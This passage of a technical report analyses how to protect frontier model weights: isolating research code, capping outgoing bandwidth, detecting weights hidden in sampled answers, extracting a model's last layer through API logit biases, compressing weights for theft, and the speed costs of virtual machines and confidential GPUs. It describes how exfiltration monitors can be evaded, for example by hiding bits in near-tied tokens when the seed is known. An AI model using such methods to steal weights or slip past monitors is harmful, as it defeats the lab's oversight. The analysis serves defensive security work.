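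Even when the launcher works correctly, a compromised orchestrator could exploit its control over where jobs run. If the weight process shared physical servers with other jobs, the orchestrator could place hostile code next to it and try a side-channel attack. It could also run the weight process on a server that an accomplice had tampered with. The key service should therefore release keys only to a fixed list of servers that run no other jobs, and the orchestrator should choose only among those.

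## Research tasks outside the boundary and the outputs sent back

The checks and limits that restrain a hijacked orchestrator also apply to honest researchers. How much they hinder researchers depends on what the work needs from the protected model. Some code needs no protected weights. Some needs a model interface, which takes data and settings and returns text, probabilities or losses. Other code needs activations or gradients, and a small part needs direct access, meaning it has to run where it can read plaintext weights.

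| Task | Access it usually needs | Exceptions and details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data preparation | No weights | Model interface if the protected model filters or writes the data |
| Small-model experiments | No weights | The small model has its own, less valuable weights |
| Evaluation harnesses | Model interface | Questions go in; answers and sometimes probabilities come out |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Model interface | The environment receives the model's actions as text and returns a score |
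| Hyperparameter search | Model interface | Settings go in and losses come out |
| Fine-tuning | Model interface | The changed weights can stay inside |
| New architectures | No weights at small scale, then a model interface | At full size, the design goes in as a compiled graph |
| Custom GPU kernels | No weights for writing and testing | Direct access to run a kernel that reads the real weights |
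| Interpretability | Activations or gradients | Direct access for studies of the weights themselves |
| Debugging a failed run | Losses and error codes, then often activations or gradients | Direct access for a few bugs |

The first seven tasks rarely need anything from inside the model, and they include much of the riskiest code. A reinforcement-learning environment, for example, runs programs that the model has just written, so it belongs in a sandbox such as gVisor on a machine without weights. The last three tasks are harder to move outside the boundary. Two existing services, one for fine-tuning and one for interpretability, give some idea of how far remote access can go.

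### Fine-tuning through Tinker

Thinking Machines, an AI company, runs a service called Tinker that trains models for its users. The user writes an ordinary Python loop, which calls a few functions on the company's servers:

1. `forward_backward` sends a batch of data and the choice of a loss function. The servers compute the gradients and keep them.
2. `optim_step` tells the servers to update the weights with those gradients.
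3. `sample` sends a prompt and returns text from the current model.
4. Further functions save and load the weights and optimizer state.

The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains that the loop can run on a laptop without a GPU. None of the functions available to it accepts a program to run next to the weights, so a poisoned plotting library on the laptop can only misuse those functions. This design is very close to the three-request weight process suggested earlier, with text generation added.

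Tinker supports only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 32 trains two thin matrices with about one million numbers in total, instead of 268 million. Thinking Machines listed full fine-tuning as planned in older documentation, but still rules it out in the current overview. Tinker is therefore good evidence that people can fine-tune models remotely, but it provides little evidence about whether they can invent new architectures that way.

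Thinking Machines lets users download the weights of the models they train. It loses little by this when the starting model is public, like the Llama model in its *Tinker Cookbook*. A lab with secret weights would have to remove the download function. Its researchers could still test their models, because a function in the *API Reference* passes newly trained weights straight to the sampling service.

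Researchers often want to write their own loss functions, and a weight process can support many of these without running the researcher's code. The weight process returns the log probability of each token in the batch. Outside it, the research code computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each log probability, then sends these derivatives back so that the weight process can finish the backward pass. For the four-million-token batch, the weight process would send out 16 MB at each step instead of four bytes.

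### Interpretability through NNsight and NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open models that researchers use through a Python library called NNsight. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), researchers write ordinary PyTorch code, but NNsight records the operations in an intervention graph instead of running them. The graph specifies where to read values from the model's computation, what to do with them and where to put the results back. NDIF runs the graph together with the model and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

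In one example, the researcher gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then outputs "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code in a script of about a dozen.

NDIF exposes much more than Tinker. Users can read and change activations, collect gradients and combine 217 basic PyTorch operations. They can't permanently change the shared model, because they work with a copy of its parameters, and they can use only models the provider has authorized them to access. These rules stop experiments from interfering with each other, but they don't keep the weights secret, since the copy contains the same numbers. A user could also feed one-hot vectors into a layer and save the outputs, which is the attack described earlier for compiled graphs. Since NDIF hosts open models, authorized users can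 download the weights anyway.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could offer the same kind of access to secret models. The graph format makes this easier because a checker can read a graph before it runs. But newer versions of NNsight's client package users' functions as Python source code, which is much harder to check. A company would also need a strict limit on saved values.

The same paper describes an older system, Anthropic's internal Garçon, which let researchers attach arbitrary code to a large model on a remote cluster. Each researcher needed a separate copy of the model because it wasn't safe to run several people's code on a shared one. Garçon's design amounts to giving researchers direct access to the weights, even though their computers are somewhere else.

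### A hardware cap on outgoing data

A permitted output could carry stolen weights, so the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave to cap the rate of outgoing data. The cap holds even if an attacker controls every computer inside and nobody notices the theft. The draft doesn't specify the rate, which is to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker.

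At 1 MB/s, copying the example's 1 TB of weights takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 10 kB/s it takes about 3.2 years. But a thief would compress the weights first:

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 10 kB/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights as stored, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 40 hours | 5.5 months |
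| 0.1 bits per weight | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |

The last two rows use compression rates from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. The researchers grouped the weights, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a small codebook, and repeated this on the remaining errors. They then trained the decompressed model on a billion tokens, compared with seven trillion in its original training. At 1.15 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost only 1.6% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

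It is unclear how well this works on frontier models. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.52 bits scored 48.5 on the same test, far below the roughly 70 its developer reports for the original, although the repair training used only 50 million tokens. The 0.1-bit figure comes from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues did not report how well the compressed model performed. They did find signs that larger models compress better. A lab setting a cap for SL5 should therefore probably plan for about one bit per weight and treat 0.1 bits as possible.

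A longer theft gives defenders more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 1%, a thief who needed 166 days to take the 144 GB copy would have a 19% chance of finishing undetected. For the 500 GB copy, which takes 579 days, the chance of finishing undetected falls to 0.3%.

This calculation treats a partial copy as nearly worthless. That is reasonable if the thief wants to run the model, because a model missing most of its layers doesn't work. It is less reasonable if the thief already has an old checkpoint and needs only the changes, or wants something small, such as an encryption key. A 32-byte key crosses a 10 kB/s link in about three milliseconds, so a bandwidth cap doesn't protect keys.

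#### Which research fits under the cap

Thiergart and colleagues state the assumption behind the cap openly: the model must be much larger than the outputs that people need from it. If it isn't, the lab needs other controls. For the example training run, with one step every ten seconds, the assumption holds for some outputs and fails badly for others:

| Output | Size per step | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
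| 1,000 logged numbers | 4 KB | 400 bytes/s |
| Log probability of every token | 16 MB | 1.6 MB/s |
| Activations from one layer, with 16,384 two-byte numbers per token | 131 GB | 13 GB/s |
| All gradients | 1 TB | 100 GB/s |

Logs fit easily under either cap. The custom loss functions described above would exceed both. Activations or gradients for whole batches can't be sent out, because a cap high enough to allow it would let a thief copy the model in seconds or minutes.

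Generated text needs an intermediate amount of bandwidth. At four bytes per token, 10 kB/s carries 2,500 tokens a second. One copy of the model serving 100 conversations at 50 tokens a second each produces twice that. Large-scale reinforcement learning runs many copies, so a lab with a 10 kB/s cap would have to keep most of its environments inside the Weight Enclave, on separate machines from those holding the weights. At 1 MB/s, 50 such copies could send their text out, but an attacker could steal well-compressed weights in less than two days.

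The SL5 draft suggests ways to save bandwidth. The weight process can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from answers and combine results before sending them. It can also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model then carries out on the wider network. That last suggestion would work better for automated research than for a person investigating why a model gave a strange answer.

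### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company that serves customers can't set a very low cap on outgoing data, because it has to send them answers. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its ASL-3 security measures included limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. It called these controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit. An attacker who takes over a serving machine could stay under such a limit by hiding weights in answers sent to customer accounts the attacker controls.

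Language models make this easy because they choose each token partly at random. If two next words are both plausible, a compromised server can pick one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. The answer still reads normally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a way to catch it:

1. A gateway records each prompt, each answer and the seed, a number that fixes all the random choices.
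2. A separate trusted server picks some answers secretly and at random, and runs the model on them again.
3. With the same seed, it can work out which token an honest server should have chosen at each position.
4. It flags tokens that honest computation is unlikely to have produced.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished answer all at once. But the server can't require an exact match, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and this sometimes changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the researchers' tests, about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token, and an attacker can hide data in the choice between them.

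For one 30-billion-parameter model, the method left an attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. They assume the attacker can't tamper with the records or the checking server and can't send information in other ways, such as through the timing of answers. The checking server also needs the weights, so it is another machine to protect.

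A patient attacker might still leave too little evidence in any single answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that combines evidence from many answers. Its score starts at 1 and changes after each answer. Suppose 2% of honest answers contain a certain kind of suspicious mismatch. At the monitor's largest permitted setting, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 25.5, and an answer without one halves it. Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, because 0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200, and its overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while prompts and software remain similar to those used for calibration.

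The researchers tested the monitor on four models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every simulated attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can confine the hidden data to places where honest errors are common, and this worked much better. On one model, the monitor caught such an attack at 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On another, it did not catch a slightly faster attack, at 0.030 bits per token, within the test's 250 answers.

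That rate is still slow for stealing a whole model. Even if every answer carried hidden data, copying 500 GB at 1 TB of text a day would take about 130 trillion tokens, or around a year and a half, and copying 144 GB would take five months. A 32-byte key needs only about 8,400 tokens, though, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect small secrets.

Replaying answers detects a server that departs from the requested computation, so it doesn't catch a research request designed to steal the weights. If a researcher's graph carries out the one-hot attack, an honest server returns the weights, and the replay matches exactly. The hardware cap still applies to this theft.

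### Extracting a production model's final layer

An attacker can also learn about weights without breaking into anything. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 by sending ordinary paid requests.

The last layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers, **h**, into one score (a logit) for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, by computing **z** = W**h**. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *h*. A model might have 100,000 tokens but only 16,384 internal numbers, so its score lists can vary in only 16,384 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than *h* full score lists can find *h* by counting those ways with standard linear algebra. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

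OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They compared the four with the reference to get four relative scores per request, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

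They also found the internal width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed their findings. They estimated that extracting the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but didn't extract either. In a model with the dimensions above and a trillion parameters, the last layer would hold about 0.16% of the weights. A companion post with the same title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that the method probably can't extract the layers below because they aren't linear.

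Google and then OpenAI restricted requests that combined biases with log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered the bias option, so the attack didn't work on its models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed the bias option and showed only the log probability of the chosen token.

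These changes made attacks harder but did not stop them. Using single log probabilities, Ellis and colleagues estimated the internal width of 32 open models with an average error of 23%, though they needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. By also using response times, they estimated the total size of models above three billion parameters to within about 53%. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, could identify a model's number format from just 20 log probabilities. Hiding log probabilities isn't enough if an interface still accepts biases. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted a small model's last layer from the chosen tokens alone, up to an unknown matrix, as before.

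These results show that a convenient option can reveal weights in ways its designers didn't expect, though they don't give an attacker a working copy of a large model. Research interfaces tend to have many more options than commercial ones. A weight process should return the log probabilities of chosen tokens by default, and full score lists only for evaluations that need them.

### Debugging and interpretability with less access

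The best argument against these limits is that researchers often don't know in advance what they are looking for. Someone with a notebook can print a tensor, notice something odd and print another. Inside a Weight Enclave, where the SL5 draft bans notebooks, each new question would need tested and signed code. An hour's investigation could take days, and a large training run may be idle in the meantime. The limits could also make a lab less safe if they discourage people from studying how its most capable models work.

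Labs can solve part of this problem with small stand-in models. If a training run fails because of a wrong tensor shape or a faulty data file, a small model with random weights will usually fail in the same way, and engineers can inspect that model freely. NNsight lets users check tensor shapes on their own computers before sending an experiment. But a small model won't reproduce a fault in one of 2,000 servers, or an instability that appears only in a very large model after months of training.

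Interpretability researchers already commonly use stand-ins. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied weaker models that scored below 40% on MMLU. This suggests that a weight boundary would leave much current work unaffected. The team considers this reliance on weaker models a problem, because some abilities appear only in the largest models. A lab that studied only small models could miss the behaviour it most needs to understand.

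For the large models, the weight process can compute summaries inside the boundary and send out only those. If the loss becomes an invalid number at step 48,000, the weight process could report the minimum, maximum, average and number of invalid values for each of 1,000 tensors. This report is 16 KB, which takes less than two seconds to send at 10 kB/s, and it would often show which layer failed first. The engineer could then rebuild that layer outside with random weights of a similar size.

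Many interpretability experiments also produce small outputs. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one prompt's run into another's to find out which parts of the model change the answer. With 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, the activations of 100 layers would total about 1.6 GB, while one four-byte score per prompt and layer would total 12.8 KB. NDIF already works this way, and it ran such experiments much faster than Petals, a system that sends activations to the user's computer and back.

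A lab could turn common methods like this into reviewed tools that researchers run with their own prompts and settings. One tool might list the prompts that activate a chosen neuron most strongly. If the researchers supplied the prompts, the tool would only have to return their index numbers. Such tools would make routine work quick, but interpretability researchers spend much of their time inventing new methods, and someone has to review each one. An attacker could also use a tool's settings to select particular weights, so its outputs still have to count towards the cap.

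Open-ended exploration will probably remain slower on the most protected models. A lab could partly make up for this by doing such work on one of its older large models, kept outside the Weight Enclave once its theft would matter much less. The SL5 draft allows lower-risk models outside the enclave, and an older frontier model is a far better stand-in than a small one.

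## What isolation costs in speed

Reviews and output limits slow researchers down, and isolation can also slow down the machines, though it barely affects arithmetic on the GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested confidential mode on NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, and found that it multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.038 seconds in confidential mode and 7.029 seconds without it.

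Other parts of a training step can lose more:

- System calls take longer in a sandbox such as gVisor.
- Memory mapping takes more work in a virtual machine, because the processor has to translate each address twice, first to the guest's memory and then to the host's.
- Copies between the CPU's memory and the GPU's normally go straight from one to the other. In confidential mode, the CPU has to encrypt the data first.
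- Traffic between GPUs in a server normally uses NVLink, which a virtual machine may not have. On Blackwell, confidential mode also encrypts it.
- Traffic between servers slows down if the GPUs lose their direct path to the network cards.

### GPU virtual machines compared with bare metal

Cloud providers rent out GPUs in virtual machines, so several have compared their speed with that of bare-metal servers, which have no hypervisor. The largest comparison comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Microsoft's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training* describes a run on 10,752 H100s in 1,344 virtual machines, which took 2% longer than NVIDIA's run on the same number of GPUs without virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Acing the Test* confirms the gap, but the two companies used different clusters, so virtualization may not explain all of it.

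Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* by running the same jobs on the same type of server with and without a virtual machine. VMware, which sells virtualization software, and dstack, which makes software for running GPU jobs, have published similar tests. Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) report the least favourable results in *MaLV-OS*.

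| Source | GPUs | Workload | Result in virtual machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 10,752 H100s | Training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 2% more time |
| Microsoft | H100s | Inference with GPT-J | 99–105% of bare-metal speed |
| Gershon and colleagues | 8 A100s | Training a translation model | 140,000 words per second instead of 147,000 (5% slower) |
| Gershon and colleagues | 16 A100s in two servers | Several training jobs | Generally less than 5% slower |
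| VMware | Several A100s with NVLink | MLPerf training | Probably 6–8% more time |
| VMware | 8 H100s | MLPerf inference | 95–104% of bare-metal speed |
| dstack | 1 AMD MI300X | Training and inference | Nearly identical |
| Bitchebe and Balmau | 1–8 V100s | Image segmentation, object detection, speech recognition | 13% more time on average, 37% at worst |

VMware's training result needs some interpretation. The company's summary gives "1.06% to 1.08%", but this probably means 1.06 to 1.08 times as long.

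Bitchebe and Balmau's 37% slowdown came from image segmentation on eight GPUs. That job prepares a lot of data on the CPU, and virtualization slows CPU work more than GPU work. The virtual machine also read its data through a shared folder, which may have added to the slowdown. A weight process should avoid most of this slowdown because data preparation would run on another host. Bitchebe and Balmau expected a larger slowdown on newer GPUs, but the A100 and H100 results in the table don't support that.

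A well-configured virtual machine seems to slow a large training job by 2–5%. However, these machines isolate customers from one another, and each customer's Python code and weights share a single guest. The results therefore show the slowdown from putting a weight process in a virtual machine, but not the slowdown from moving the research code out of that machine.

### What a virtual machine has to expose

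Gershon and colleagues' virtual machines had poor network performance with default settings, and tuning improved it by a factor of 2 to 10.

GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, data goes through the CPU's memory, crossing the link between the CPU and the network card's side of the server twice. Gershon and colleagues measured how fast 1,024 GPUs could combine their data. With 8 MB messages, GPUDirect RDMA reached 2 GB/s, while TCP, the ordinary network protocol, reached 0.2 GB/s. With messages of 500 MB or more, GPUDirect RDMA reached 20–30 GB/s and TCP about 6 GB/s.

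Making this work in virtual machines involved turning on Address Translation Services, which a compromised device might abuse to bypass the IOMMU. The fastest configuration is therefore not the safest, which is another reason to give the weight process a whole server.

Losing NVLink slows transfers even more. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in a confidential virtual machine. When they disabled NVLink, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to TCP at about 10 MB/s. Moving the 62.5 GB of weights on one of the example's GPUs would take about 0.12 seconds with NVLink and 1.7 hours over TCP.

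The virtual machine also needs accurate information about the server's layout. A typical GPU server has two processors, each with its own memory and its own nearby GPUs and network cards. Without that information, the virtual machine may put data in the wrong processor's memory or send it through a distant network card. Gershon and colleagues reproduced the real layout inside the virtual machine, but they reported only the combined gain from all their changes, so it's unclear how much this one contributed.

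Huge pages reduce the work of translating memory addresses. Linux normally divides memory into 4 KB pages, so a server with 1.5 TB of memory has about 370 million of them. With 2 MB pages it has about 700,000, and the processor can keep a much larger share of its translations in a fast cache. Gershon and colleagues found that some jobs ran slightly faster in a virtual machine than on bare metal. They attribute this to settings such as huge pages, which they hadn't used on the bare-metal server.

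### GPU workloads under gVisor

There is much less evidence about gVisor's speed. Perot argues, reasonably but without measurements, that GPU workloads should lose little speed because they do little input and output and because sending code to a GPU takes few system calls. The tests in gVisor's *Performance Guide* ran on small cloud machines without GPUs.

A system call took 12 microseconds under gVisor in Yedidia's test. At roughly that rate, a training process that makes 1,000 calls in a ten-second step would take 12 milliseconds to make them, or about 0.1% of the step. A serving process that makes 100 calls in a 20-millisecond decoding step would take 1.2 milliseconds, or 6%. For training across several servers, the lack of RDMA in Google's gVisor service would probably matter far more.

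### Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that confidential mode had little effect on inference with one GPU. Yin and Wang's newer study and Verma and Drean's *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) cover both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a single server of eight B200s with the mode on and off. In the table, H100s and H200s are Hopper GPUs, and B200s and B300s are Blackwell.

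| Work | GPUs | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-GPU inference | H100 generation | Less than 7% for most queries | Zhu, Yin and colleagues |
| Single-GPU inference | H200 | 11% lower throughput with default scheduling, 1% with simpler scheduling | Yin and Wang |
| Single-GPU inference | B200 | 34–39% lower throughput with unmodified software, less than 1% for most loads with patched software | Asad and Grunseid |
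| Single-GPU inference | B300 | 1–28% lower throughput, depending on the workload | Yin and Wang |
| Multi-GPU inference | H200s | About 14% under full load | Verma and Drean |
| Multi-GPU inference | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5% lower throughput on four, about 3% on eight | Asad and Grunseid |
| Multi-GPU inference | 8 B300s | 49–118% more time per token with unmodified vLLM | Verma and Drean |
| Training | 8 H200s | 22% more time, or 48% with LoRA | Verma and Drean |
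| Training | 8 B200s | 11–13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | 8 B300s | 27% more time, or 42% with LoRA | Verma and Drean |

Many of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The 14% for Hopper is a planning figure for busy systems in general, not a measurement of one multi-GPU setup. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs all its models in confidential mode, although their results are among the least favorable to that mode.

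Software affects the slowdown as much as hardware does. On eight B200s, the slowdown also depends on the type of request. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 14% when the model generated only 256 tokens per answer. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

Training is harder to tune. LoRA slows down more than full training because it does less arithmetic in each step but needs much of the same coordination. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but Verma and Drean's results suggest that encryption is only part of the cause. Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, yet confidential mode added 9–13 microseconds to each small exchange between GPUs, compared with 10–15 on Blackwell. Verma and Drean suspect that the delay comes from extra setup work in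 the GPU's firmware.

NVLink's switches can normally add up data from several GPUs in transit, which saves bandwidth and GPU time. In Blackwell's confidential mode, the switches have no access to plaintext, so the GPUs have to do the addition themselves.

#### Why copying suffers most

In confidential mode, data moving between the CPU and the GPU must pass through the encrypted bounce buffer described earlier. In Yin and Wang's test on a B300, this reduced the speed of copies to the GPU from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption uses only about one processor core per GPU at a time, so adding more threads doesn't help.

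Small copies are slow because each one takes a fixed amount of time to set up. A serving program normally prepares the next step while it copies the latest token back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the program stops until the copy finishes, leaving the GPU idle. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%. The patched software recovers most of the loss by moving the copy to a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

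Starting a GPU kernel also takes longer in confidential mode, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5 on a single B200. CUDA graphs reduce this overhead by recording a sequence of kernels once and then starting all of them with one command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each decoding step 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 4% longer when one graph contained the whole step.

The two teams disagree about why unmodified vLLM is slow. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to about 185 separate launches in each step. Yin and Wang traced almost all of the slowdown they measured to small copies that allocate new memory each time, which took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. The teams used different models and versions of vLLM, so both may be right. In either case, the remedy is to cross between CPU and GPU less often.

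Isolation slows faster GPUs by a larger percentage, because they speed up the arithmetic but not the copies. The same vLLM workload lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and 26% on a B300.

Workloads that mostly copy data slow down the most. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly switched one H100 between several models and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode. In Yin and Wang's tests, restoring saved intermediate results from CPU memory increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

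Better software can also speed up model loading. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model onto a B300 took 287 seconds with the default loader. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight GPU contexts in advance and copying through all of them at once.

### A budget for a ten-second training step

Suppose a research process runs under gVisor on its own host and sends each training step to the weight process as one compiled graph. The weight process runs in a virtual machine on an eight-GPU server. The batch is 16 MB, as in the running example, and a 10-gigabit link connects the hosts.

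| Item | Calculation | Added time | Measured or assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System calls in gVisor | 1,000 calls at 12 µs | 12 ms | Time per call measured, number assumed |
| Sending the batch | 16 MB at 1.25 GB/s | 13 ms | Assumed |
| Graph request and reply | One round trip of 50 µs | 0.05 ms | Assumed |
| Virtual machine | 2–5% of the step | 200–500 ms | Measured on cloud and IBM servers |
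| **Total without confidential mode** | | **225–525 ms (2–5%)** | |
| Confidential mode | 11–13% of the step | 1,100–1,300 ms | Measured on eight B200s |
| **Total with confidential mode** | | **1.3–1.8 s (13–18%)** | |

Without confidential mode, the virtual machine causes nearly all the slowdown. A lab that gives the weight process its own physical server could leave out the virtual machine, and the split would then add only about 25 milliseconds, or 0.25%. Fetching batches in advance would hide most of that delay. Encrypting checkpoints takes seven seconds once an hour, which adds 0.2% even if training has to wait for it.

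Computing a custom loss function outside the boundary, as described earlier, would send 16 MB out and 16 MB back in the middle of the step. The GPUs would wait about 26 milliseconds, plus the time to compute the loss. This is still less than 1% of the step.

The confidential-mode figure may be too low for other training software. With the 27% overhead that Verma and Drean measured on B300s, the mode would add 2.7 seconds instead of 1.1–1.3. The figure also leaves out traffic between servers, because both teams trained on only eight GPUs.

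According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Data for another server has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. Suppose each GPU has to send 20 GB to other servers in every step. A 400-gigabit network card could send this directly in 0.4 seconds, but the bounce buffer, at about 10 GB/s, would take two seconds. Training software can overlap some of the transfer with arithmetic, but if each GPU had to send 100 GB, the transfer alone would take as long as the original step.

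This is probably the largest gap in the evidence, since a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs across many servers. A future standard for trusted devices, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data directly. Asad and Grunseid expect it to remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers they tested didn't support it.

### A budget for a 20-millisecond decoding step

A decoding step has 500 times less room for delays. In each step, the research process sends one request and the weight process returns one new token for each user.

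| Item | Calculation | Added time | Measured or assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph request and reply | One round trip of 50 µs | 0.05 ms | Assumed |
| Virtual machine | 0–5% of the step | 0–1 ms | Measured on H100s |
| **Total without confidential mode** | | **0.05–1.05 ms (0–5%)** | |
| Confidential mode, tuned software | About 3% of the step | 0.6 ms | Measured on eight B200s |
| **Total with tuned confidential mode** | | **0.65–1.65 ms (3–8%)** | |
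| Confidential mode, unmodified vLLM, instead of tuned software | About 40% of the step | 8 ms | Measured on one B300 |

Each user would get 46–48 tokens a second instead of 50 with tuned software, and about 35 with unmodified vLLM. The vLLM figure is fairly reliable for that setup, because Yin and Wang measured a step of almost the same length, which grew from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. Six of the slow copies per step account for about 8 milliseconds of the increase.

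The budget assumes that the weight process chooses the tokens. If a researcher tried a new way of choosing them outside the boundary, the weight process would have to send out a score for every token in the vocabulary. With 100 users, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the scores would total 20 MB per step. Sending them would take 16 milliseconds on the 10-gigabit link and reduce each user's speed to about 28 tokens a second. The researcher would do better to put the new method into the compiled graph.

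### Where the slowdown would be crippling

Sending operations one at a time severely slows decoding but barely slows training, as the earlier dispatch calculation showed. A person typing commands in a notebook wouldn't notice 50 microseconds per command either, so waiting for tests and signatures delays interactive work much more than the network does.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs can slow training severely on older hardware. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the others. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for confidential training on several Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine, so the researchers wrote their own GPU kernels to encrypt the gradients. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.7 times as long on average,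 and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2.

Most of the delay came from encrypting many small messages. Combining them into larger ones reduced the GPT-2 slowdown to about threefold. Splitting the model between two GPUs, instead of copying it to both, made training only 21% slower. These results are more relevant to a lab that wants to follow the SL5 draft standard on Hopper GPUs, because it would have to add its own encryption to NVLink. They don't cover NVIDIA's own confidential mode on Hopper, for which Verma and Drean measured a 22% slowdown in full training.

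Copying large amounts of data across the weight boundary is impractical on any hardware. On the 10-gigabit link, sending the 131 GB of activations from one layer would take 105 seconds per step, and sending all the gradients would take more than 13 minutes. A lab could buy a network 100 times as fast, but the cap on outgoing data would still block both transfers.
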